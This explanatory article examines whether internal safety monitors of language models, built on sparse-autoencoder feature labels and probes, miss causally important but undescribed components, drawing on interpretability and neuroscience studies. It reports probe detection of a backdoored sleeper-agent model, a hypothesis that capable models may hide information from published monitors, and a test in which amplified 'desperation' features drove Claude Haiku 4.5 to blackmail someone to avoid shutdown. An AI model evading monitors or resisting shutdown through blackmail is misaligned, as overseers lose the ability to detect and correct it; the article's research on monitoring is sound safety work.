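# Should Safety Monitoring Cover Model Components That Resist Functional Description?

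## Features, components and monitors that read a model's internals

A safety monitor runs alongside an AI model and raises an alarm when the model seems to be doing something its operators would not want. Most monitors of language models read the text of the model's actions, answers and reasoning. Others read the numbers inside the model while it runs. Researchers have attached human-readable labels to part of this internal activity, and one family of monitors relies on those labels. The rest has no accepted description, but deleting pieces of it often changes what the model writes. Whether a monitor can safely ignore the unlabeled part is an open question.

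The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. This gives monitors that read the reasoning text less evidence, so internal monitoring has become more important. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models in AISI's tests had only reached problems of about six minutes.

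### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, the vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) likens it to a shared memory. Attention heads add information from other positions in the text, while blocks called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) add what they compute from the vector at a single position.

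Activations are the values that all these parts take on a particular input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A neuron is one of the numbers inside an MLP. The model computes it by taking a weighted sum of the incoming vector and applying a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. A component is any part that a researcher can single out and alter, such as a neuron, an attention head, a direction in activation space or a leftover vector.

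*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a neuron that is easy to label. It is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing it pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are harder to label because they are "polysemantic", which means they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Changing a polysemantic neuron affects the model's behaviour on each of those concepts.

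The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0 | 1 |
| Concept B | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| Concept C | 0.87 | −0.5 |

Neuron 1 now responds to two of the concepts and neuron 2 to all three, so neither has a simple label, although each concept still has a distinct direction. But the directions interfere with each other, so measuring along A's direction gives −0.5 instead of zero when only B is present. A threshold removes this interference as long as the concepts rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions at nearly right angles to each other, and the interference between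 any two of them is much smaller.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and co-workers showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Still, the hypothesis explains why most labelling work has moved from neurons to directions in activation space. A feature is a direction that people have been able to tie to a concept, and its strength on a given input is roughly the projection of the activation vector onto that direction. This definition is an approximation that often works, though some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces instead.

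### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions, and where the labels come from

Nobody knows the directions in advance. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Write h for the activation vector at one layer and one token. The SAE first encodes it and then decodes it:

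z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

In the first equation, E is a matrix with one row per dictionary entry, and multiplying it by h scores how well h matches each entry. The vector b shifts those scores and the function σ turns the low ones into zeros, so b sets how good a match must be to stay above zero. The result, z, is a list several times longer than h in which almost everything is zero. Each position in z is a latent. In the second equation, each column of D is the direction belonging to one latent. D z adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strength, and adding the constant baseline c gives the rebuilt activation ĥ.

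Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make this quantity small, on average, over a large body of text:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the true activation and the copy. The second is the total activity in z, weighted by λ. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse copy. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the k highest scores, with k commonly between 32 and 150. The reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, and in practice it is never zero.

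This procedure does not label the latents, each of which is a row and a column of numbers. To label a latent, researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what the passages have in common. Language models can now generate labels from the passages automatically, which makes this feasible for very large dictionaries. A label based only on the top passages is a guess. Researchers can test it by checking whether it predicts the latent's activity on new text, and by turning the latent up or down to see whether the output shifts as the label implies. A label that passes is a functional description, meaning a statement of what the component responds to and what it does that is good enough to predict its behaviour on new inputs.

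Even a good label can mislead someone who relies on it as a detector. Barez and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, in which a latent for words starting with S stays at zero on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. They also report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. So which parts of a model count as described depends partly on which SAE someone trained.

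### Feature-based monitors and probes

A feature-based monitor encodes each activation with an SAE, checks the latents whose labels bear on safety (such as deception or explosives) and raises an alarm when one of them passes a threshold. It reads only a few entries of z, so neither an unlabelled latent nor anything in e can set it off. Its great advantage is that each alarm comes with a reason, which a human reviewer can check against the conversation. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that dictionary methods identify which latents are active but not the mechanisms that act on them, which lie in the model's weights. A reviewer therefore learns that the "explosives" latent is active, but not whether the model is about to explain how to make explosives or refuse.

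A probe skips the dictionary. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, that works on the whole activation vector:

score = g(w · h + t)

Here w holds one learned weight for every number in h, t is a constant, and g turns the result into something like a probability. A researcher gathers activations from cases with and without some property and fits w to tell them apart. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 example in which MacDiarmid and co-workers tested a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted backdoor that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. They set w to the average difference between activations on short texts where the model answers yes to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous and activations on short texts where it answers no. None of these texts contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The resulting score separated triggered from ordinary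 inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input outscored a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. MacDiarmid and co-workers thought this worked because the backdoor left a trace large enough to show up along many directions, and a subtler behaviour might not.

Sawant and Krejčí call probes "thermometers". A probe's reading shows that information is present at some depth of the network, but not whether or how the model uses it. This may be good enough for an alarm, but it isn't enough for an explanation.

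A linear probe can use information that a feature-based monitor misses. Since h = ĥ + e, the sum inside the probe splits into w · ĥ + w · e + t. The middle term comes from the part of the activation that the dictionary missed, and a feature-based monitor has no equivalent term. The probe's coverage is still incomplete, because it reduces thousands of numbers to one and ignores anything orthogonal to w. Someone also has to think of the property to probe for in advance and find examples of it.

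### Three ways to resist description

The label "undescribed" covers components that have rather little in common. A polysemantic neuron resists description because it activates on many different things, so even plentiful observations of it don't reveal a role. A larger SAE sometimes helps by splitting a latent that is active on every sense of "bank", for example, into one for investment banks and one for river banks.

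The activity of other components stays flat across every variable researchers test, or the passages that activate them most have nothing visible in common. One possible explanation is that researchers haven't tested the right variable. Another is that people lack a word for it, since a model may well use coherent, reusable concepts with no natural human description, a possibility that Barez and colleagues consider underexplored. Or the component may not represent anything.

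Some activity falls outside the SAE's dictionary altogether, in e. Researchers have no recurring entries to label there, because the SAE gives only a different leftover vector at each token. They can still delete that vector or train a probe on it.

These cases cause different problems for a feature-based monitor. An alarm on a polysemantic neuron would produce false alarms, because the neuron is often active for harmless reasons. A component with an untested role or a leftover vector is more likely to cause a missed detection, because it has no label to attach an alarm to.

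### Causal importance

None of this would matter much if the undescribed parts were idle. To find out, researchers use ablation: they remove or replace a component's activity and see what changes. Causal importance is the size of that change in the output or in the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. For the loss, one runs the same text through the model twice:

importance of C = loss with C ablated − loss with C intact

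Ablating a neuron usually means setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts. Ablating a direction w means subtracting the part of h that lies along it, which leaves h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w. Ablating the reconstruction error means feeding ĥ to the next layer in place of h.

A large difference shows that the model was relying on the component for those texts, but not what it was using the component for. A small difference does not prove that the component was unused. Barez and colleagues caution that behaviour can survive a removal because the model holds the same information elsewhere or reaches the same result by another route. Large differences can also overstate a component's importance. Setting a neuron to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and some of the damage may come from that unusual value rather than from the loss of the neuron.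 Using the neuron's average value instead reduces this problem but does not quite remove it.

### Hidden danger or bookkeeping

A component can thus have high causal importance and no functional description. There are two rival accounts of what such components are doing.

According to the hidden-danger hypothesis, components that resist functional description carry computation that matters for safety, and a monitor built on labels misses it. Barez and colleagues call the resulting false confidence perhaps "the most insidious risk" of interpretability work. They imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation, while the circuit sits in the other 70%. In another version of the hypothesis, capable models may learn to encode information in forms that resist analysis once developers deploy or publish their monitoring methods. The undescribed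 components would then hold the information the monitor is meant to detect.

The more deflationary bookkeeping hypothesis holds that these components keep the computation in order without representing any particular content. They might, for example, track position in the text or set how confident the next prediction should be. The work is spread over many components, so no single one has much of a role to describe. On this view, ablating them hurts performance without removing any facts, much as scrambling a book's page numbers would make it harder to use.

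If the undescribed part of a model contains harmful computation, a probe trained on that part alone should separate harmful from harmless behaviour, even where the labelled features show no sign of harm. Ablating the right piece of it should also change a harmful behaviour, such as deception, while leaving the model's other writing as good as before. If the undescribed part does bookkeeping, its activity should track properties such as token position or confidence, regardless of topic. Ablating it should then damage harmless and harmful text similarly, and a monitor that also reads the undescribed part should catch nothing that the labelled features miss.

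The penalty on ‖z‖₁ pushes SAEs to understate how active their latents are (shrinkage). Suppose a labelled deception feature comes out at 80% of its true strength. The other 20% points in the same direction and ends up in the leftover e, where a probe could detect deception that the labelled feature already showed. A harmful signal in e therefore supports the hidden-danger hypothesis only to the extent that it adds information the labelled features lack. Even within a single model, most of the undescribed part may be bookkeeping while a small piece is harmful.

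## Units that matter although they respond to nothing in particular

Researchers usually describe a neuron by what it responds to. They first tested whether networks depend most on the neurons with the clearest descriptions in image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes such as "cat" or "truck". They found that how clearly a neuron could be described was largely unrelated to how much the network depended on it.

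### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, gave every unit in their networks two scores. A unit was a single neuron in their simplest network and a feature map in the others (a feature map is a group of neurons that apply the same pattern detector at every position in the image). They adapted the first score, the class selectivity index, from neuroscience:

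selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, so by this measure it responds to nothing in particular. The second score was ablation impact, the rise in the network's loss on test images when the researchers clamped the unit to zero.

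In a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between units' selectivity and their impact was only 0.095. (A value of 1 would mean that both scores put the units in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.) Many highly selective units had almost no impact. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the less selective units tended to matter more. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

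The index gives a low score to any unit that carries a little information about every class, an obvious weakness that Morcos and colleagues acknowledged. They therefore repeated the experiments with mutual information, which counts information about many classes, and got similar results. A harder problem is that units can respond to things other than classes. A fur detector is easy to describe, but its class selectivity is low because many animals have fur. The experiments therefore show that class labels are a poor guide to importance, which is somewhat weaker than showing that all descriptions are a poor guide.

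Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They accepted the finding about average performance but argued that the average was the wrong measure. One of their networks recognised 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

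More than half of the units in the bed unit's layer were also important to particular classes, in that removing any one of them lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The worst-affected class tended to lose more when the removed unit was more selective. Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when each unit was removed, using only what the unit responded to. They were right about 39% of the time, compared with roughly 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. So a description of what a unit responds to carries a lot of information about its job, but predictions based on it were still wrong for most units.

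The behaviours that matter for safety monitoring are rare. Removing a component that matters only when a model deceives someone would barely change the model's average loss on ordinary text, so anyone looking for such a component has to measure importance on the deceptive behaviour itself.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to a method that both sides had used. Removing a unit from a finished network shows what happens to a network whose other parts developed with that unit in place. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units at all. Redundancy between units can also hide what any one of them contributes. So they controlled selectivity during training, by adding a term to the loss:

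loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training minimizes the loss, so a positive α encourages selective units and a negative α discourages them. In the network ResNet18, mild discouragement cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped back to its starting level. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at a strong setting.

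The penalty might have just spread each class signal over several units, where a weighted sum could still recover it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums and found that these became less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers. This is fairly strong evidence that a network can work well without class-selective units, but it is limited to image classifiers and doesn't rule out that the less selective units responded to something nameable, like fur.

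### How the replacement value changes the score

The measured impact of ablating a unit depends partly on what the researcher puts in its place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) splits the damage into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit held about the current input, and it is the only part that reflects what the unit was contributing. Spoofing is the damage from the replacement value itself, either because it puts the network in an unfamiliar state or because later layers process it as if it described some other input.

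To isolate deletion, they replace the component's activity with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_a(x), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's output on input x, M_a(x) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. Fixing the component at a constant deletes all the information it carries about x. No other replacement that ignores x can do less damage on average than the best constant, a*. A random replacement, for instance, is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as a*. If another replacement that ignores x does more damage than a*, the excess must therefore be spoofing.

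Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that name two people and stop where one is giving something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. They used counterfactual ablation as the reference for comparison. It replaces a component's value with the value from the same sentence with different names. This changes little except the information being studied, but it requires matched sentences, which are hard to construct for most behaviours.

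| Ablation method | What replaces the activity | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | The average over the task's inputs | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | The value from another random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | The least harmful constant | 100% | 0.907 |

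So for a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. The ranking of components also changed, so the choice of method affects which ones look important. But Morcos and colleagues found that clamping feature maps to their averages did more damage than clamping them to zero, perhaps because zero is a common value in such networks.

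In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that mattered for the answers. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the margin on rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons would count as part of how the model recalls capitals.

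Then Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their values on *other* capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The neurons had almost the same activity on every question. They typically deviated from their average by 0.12, against a typical size of 2.53. The model depended on this signal, but the signal held no detectable information about any particular question, much like the supply voltage in an electronic circuit. This result fits the bookkeeping hypothesis well, though the neurons may vary more on text unrelated to capitals. A monitor reading them would get no information about which capital the model was being asked for, despite their high causal importance.

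### Single units, groups and backups

Language models have so many neurons that the effect of removing one is often too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to rank the 250,880 MLP neurons in one model by how much removing each one changed the loss on the model's written reasoning. The median change was 0.000024, well below the smallest change the researchers could distinguish from rounding noise (about 0.0001). When they ranked the neurons separately on two halves of the data, the rankings had a correlation of 0.059. Apart from the few neurons whose removal wrecks a language model, it makes little sense to rank neurons by this measure.

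A single neuron can matter a great deal for one answer even if its effect doesn't show up in an average over all text. Yavuz also used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step ("France"). In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the correct one. Changing random neurons never had this effect. Often fewer than 12 neurons were enough, and in several cases one was enough.

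The same experiment shows that more than one group of neurons can be important to the same answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each dozen, and in 17 of the 28 successful cases found two subsets that shared no neurons and could each switch the answer alone. Some of the effect was also disruption, since copying in values from a question unrelated to France removed most of the model's preference for the correct answer.

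Redundancy of this kind makes importance scores too low, and compensation elsewhere in the network can do the same. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating one attention layer of a language model causes another layer to partly compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers had backups, but ablating a head usually still left a small, noticeable change.

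Some of this apparent repair may instead come from components that work against each other even in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) presents evidence that such opposition exists. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of a word and a second head, reacting to the first, subtracts 1. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The network appears to have repaired a third of the damage, although no backup has switched on. Whether the cause is a backup or a lost subtraction, the measured drop understates the first head's direct contribution.

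### What an ablation can prove

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal, when a model declines a harmful request, to show what each kind of evidence can establish. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows only that the layer contains information about refusal. If altering the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. That doesn't establish that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

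A label written from a component's most active passages is evidence of what triggers the component, while an ablation is evidence of what changes downstream when it is missing. A component can therefore have a large effect without a clear trigger. It can also have a clear trigger and no effect. For example, *CRANE* (2026) reports that intervening on neurons active mainly for one language does not reliably damage the model's command of that language.

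Failing to find a description of a unit does not prove that none exists. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only when someone brings a magnet near. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn of the opposite mistake, which is to think we understand a unit because we have a vivid picture of what excites it. They want researchers to treat such a picture as a hypothesis about the unit's function and then test it.

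An ablation can show that a component's activity makes a difference under the conditions tested. To show that the component carries particular content, a researcher has to swap in activity that differs in that content and little else. To show that a behaviour depends on one component alone, the researcher also has to rule out other components that could produce the same behaviour.

### Circuits, selectors and steering in language models

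Work from 2026 has made it much easier to find the neurons behind a given behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour, for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated each neuron's contribution with attribution, which uses gradients computed back from the output, so they didn't have to ablate every neuron separately. They kept the top-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activity.

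About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 reproduced its normal preference almost perfectly. Ablating only those 200 nearly eliminated the preference. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller. This is encouraging for researchers who want to avoid the reconstruction error of SAEs, since neurons capture all of the MLP's activity.

However, a small circuit can still be hard to read. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, were typically polysemantic and much harder to interpret than SAE features. Arora and colleagues labeled their neurons automatically, and the labels worked well in places. They traced how their model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons with high scores, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels. The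 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and turning the groups up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six. The other 234 high-scoring neurons had less helpful labels.

The labels did worse on arithmetic. One neuron contributed to the answer almost only when the sum of two numbers ended in 7, yet its label was about the format of years in texts on US presidents and historical timelines. Another tracked sums ending in 1, but its label mentioned the word "and" before lists. Arora and colleagues found these roles by sorting the sums by their last digit and checking which neurons' contributions followed it. The labels missed the roles because they came from general text, where the last digits of sums rarely come up. The researchers could describe these important neurons only because they knew which variable to test, and that is much less obvious for deception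 or sabotage.

Attribution needs checking, because a method can rank neurons consistently and still be wrong about which ones matter. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven ways of ranking neurons (here, single rows of a model's weight matrices). They deleted the 30% of rows that each method ranked lowest and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Ranking by average activity gave nearly the same order with 8 text samples as with 128 (a correlation of 0.994), but deleting the rows it ranked lowest from a Llama model raised perplexity to about 140,000. Two attribution methods had less stable rankings, yet deleting their lowest-ranked rows gave perplexities of only 98 and 830. A component's average activity is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

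Eswar and colleagues then used two attribution methods to find rows that specifically push the model towards complying with harmful requests. Deleting these rows raised refusal of hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%, while deleting random rows from the same layers had a far smaller effect. The edited model also refused many more harmless requests on a difficult test set. The two methods chose sets of rows that overlapped by only 3–6%, yet deleting either set increased refusal of harmful requests. Eswar and colleagues did not test whether any set was necessary. A monitor that covers only one set could therefore miss harmful compliance that runs through other rows.

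Labelled features that appear to have the same meaning can also have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that both seem to mean "green", judging by the passages that activate them and the words they promote. Both are active when someone asks Claude the colour of grass, but only one of them changes the answer (to "Red") when suppressed. The other connects to later features for writing colour codes, and suppressing it changes the answer when someone asks for the hex code for green.

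Anthropic tested whether these later connections help predict which features matter. In each of ten groups of similar-looking features, only one changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than chance, when it saw only the passages that activate each feature, which are the standard basis for a label. Adding the words each feature promotes and its downstream connections improved the score modestly, to 0.355, though the test was very small.

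The same note describes several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 that appeared to represent desperation. When the researchers amplified them in a test scenario where the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone, only one made the model resort to blackmail. The others connected to later features about merely discussing desperation. A feature-based monitor built from standard labels could easily track the wrong feature, so it would be useful to add downstream connections to the labels.

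They would less clearly help with components that are always on. Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons whose attribution scores were high enough to put them in the circuits for every dataset, at many positions in the text. The neurons were active all the time and seemed to carry nothing specific to the task. The researchers removed them by hand to make the circuits easier to read, but nobody has said what these neurons do.

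## Mixed selectivity and what a population can reveal that a neuron cannot

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty in brains. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers long tried to find the feature of the world that activates each neuron, and sorted neurons into categories accordingly. This worked well in early visual cortex but much less well in areas that control movement or combine several kinds of information, where many neurons respond to many different features. Researchers have since turned more towards reading whole groups of neurons at once. Mixed selectivity, a neuron's response to combinations of variables instead of one variable alone, connects the two approaches.

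### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed neurons

Take an experiment with two yes/no variables, a and b, each equal to 0 or 1. One formula covers any neuron's average response in the four possible cases:

r = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b + β₃ab

A neuron with pure selectivity responds to one variable, so only β₁ or only β₂ differs from zero. In linear mixed selectivity both do, but β₃ is zero, so a has the same effect whether or not b is present. In nonlinear mixed selectivity β₃ is not zero, and the effect of a depends on b. Here are three invented neurons, with responses in spikes per second:

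| | Neither | a only | b only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Linear mixed | 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

For the last neuron, a adds 6 spikes when b is absent and removes 2 when b is present. "Responds to a" would be a poor label for it, and so would "responds to b". (Some SAE latents change meaning with context in a similar way.)

The idea comes from *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013), which analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. The neurons responded to mixtures of several aspects of the task, in patterns so varied that they looked disordered. Rigotti and colleagues could read each aspect from the population even after they had eliminated single neurons' selectivity for it. They argued that this variety was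 useful because nonlinear mixtures let simple downstream neurons compute many more functions of the same inputs.

### The exclusive-or example

The smallest case that shows this advantage is the exclusive-or, "a or b but not both". Suppose one neuron's activity equals a and another's equals b. A linear readout, like a linear probe, answers "yes" if the weighted sum w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold t. To get the exclusive-or right, it has to satisfy four conditions:

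- a only: w₁ > t
- b only: w₂ > t
- neither: 0 ≤ t
- both: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights works. On a graph of the two neurons' activity, the four cases are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

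A linear mixed neuron doesn't help, because a readout of a and b can already form any weighted sum of them. A neuron that codes the product ab does help:

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the exclusive-or, written as a weighted sum of three neurons. The third neuron lifts one corner of the square out of the page, so the four cases become the corners of a triangular pyramid. A plane can separate any group of these corners from the rest.

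There are 16 ways to sort four cases into "yes" and "no", since each case can go either way. With a and b alone, 14 of them are linearly readable. The two exceptions are the exclusive-or and its opposite, "both or neither". With ab added, all 16 are readable. If f₀₀, f₁₀, f₀₁ and f₁₁ are the desired answers in the four cases (the first digit is a, the second b), the readout is:

f₀₀ + (f₁₀ − f₀₀)a + (f₀₁ − f₀₀)b + (f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀)ab

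The gain grows quickly with more variables. Three yes/no variables give eight cases and 256 ways to sort them into two groups. A linear readout can make 104 of these groupings from three pure neurons, and all 256 if the population also has neurons for all the products of the variables. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* generalizes this using dimensionality, the minimum number of coordinates needed to specify all the population's responses. The number of distinctions a linear readout can make grows exponentially with dimensionality.

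The extra neuron doesn't have to be as neat as ab. Call the activity of the nonlinear mixed neuron in the first table r, and combine it with the pure neurons a and b:

(r − 2 − 2a + b) / 4

This equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, which is the exclusive-or again. Any neuron with a nonzero β₃ would also work, although a small β₃ requires large weights, which amplify noise. So a neuron with no sensible label can supply what the readout lacks.

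### Mice that had to combine a memory with a view

Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, gave mice a task with this structure. Each mouse ran down a virtual T-shaped maze with black or white walls at the start. After a gap of about a second, black walls appeared on one side and white walls on the other, and the mouse had to turn towards the colour it had seen first. The correct turn was an exclusive-or of the remembered colour and the current view, so neither alone was enough to choose a side. After two to four months of training, the mice were right about 90% of the time.

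Kira and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the visual, parietal and retrosplenial cortex (the last is involved in spatial memory). Mixed neurons typically fired about six times as much for one of the four combinations of memory and view as for the others. The researchers measured nonlinearity, on a scale from 0 to 1, as how much the current view's effect differed between the two memories. It averaged 0.54 in the mixed neurons of trained mice. The mixing was largely a product of learning, because in mice that ran through the same maze without learning the task, mixed neurons were rarer and averaged 0.27, not far above the 0.2 or so expected by chance.

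Very few neurons coded only the correct turn. Of those that carried information about it early enough to influence the choice, about 85% also carried information about the memory, the view or both. A search for "turn left" neurons would have found little, although the population encoded the correct turn. In principle, a nonlinear readout could have computed the turn from pure neurons, but even with such a readout, mixed neurons gave more accurate results than pure ones, despite being no more numerous.

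The mixed signal also varied with behaviour. When a mouse turned the wrong way, the retrosplenial neurons carried 86% less information about the correct turn. Silencing a large part of the retrosplenial cortex reduced performance to 56%, close to guessing. However, this silenced both pure and mixed neurons, so it doesn't show that the mixing itself caused correct choices. Kira and colleagues acknowledge that showing this would require manipulating the mixed neurons directly.

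### Mixing as protection against noise

Mixed neurons also appear where a task gives no reason to combine the variables. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) offers an explanation based on noise. The paper considers stimuli with K features, such as colour and shape, each of which can take n values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of O feature values. For example, an order-1 code has separate neurons for red and for square, while an order-2 code has a neuron for red squares.

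Two quantities determine how well a code withstands noise. The first is energy, which here equals the number of active neurons. The second is the distance between the population's responses to the two stimuli that are easiest to confuse. Johnston and colleagues show that:

squared distance / energy = 2O / K

For a red square, the order-1 code has two active neurons. Changing the square to a triangle switches one neuron off and another on, so the squared distance is 2 and the ratio is 1. The order-2 code has one active neuron and the same squared distance, so its ratio is 2. For the same energy, its responses lie further apart, and noise is less likely to turn one into another. The approximate error rate is:

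error rate ≈ N × Q(SNR × √(O / 2K))

N is the number of stimuli at the smallest distance from the true one, SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and Q(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds y. With two colours, two shapes and an SNR of 9, the formula gives about 7 errors per million for the pure code and 3 per ten billion for the mixed one.

More mixing requires a larger population. With six features of ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons, an order-3 code 20,000 and a fully mixed code a million. A fully mixed code also makes larger errors when it fails, since it is as likely to confuse an angle of 90° with 180° as with 100°. Johnston and colleagues therefore expect intermediate mixing in many cases.

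The evidence comes from a reanalysis of recordings from the parietal cortex of monkeys that sorted moving patterns into categories while sometimes making an unrelated eye movement. Of 61 neurons, 31 responded to specific combinations of category and eye movement, even though the monkeys didn't need to combine the two. This fits the argument that mixing protects against noise, but mixing might also arise by default. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes simulations of a reservoir network, which has random, fixed internal connections. Of its 1,000 neurons, 99.9% showed nonlinear mixing. Language models don't produce random spikes or use energy for each spike, so default mixing seems a more natural explanation for them than protection against noise.

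### How common nonlinear mixing is

In some experiments, nonlinear mixing is rare. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li et al., 2022) reports recordings from two monkeys that had to judge whether two squares, shown three seconds apart, appeared in the same place. A neuron counted as nonlinearly mixed if its location preference changed between the first square and the second. Only 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%) qualified. The statistical test had a 5% false-positive rate, so the parietal figure is no higher than expected by chance.

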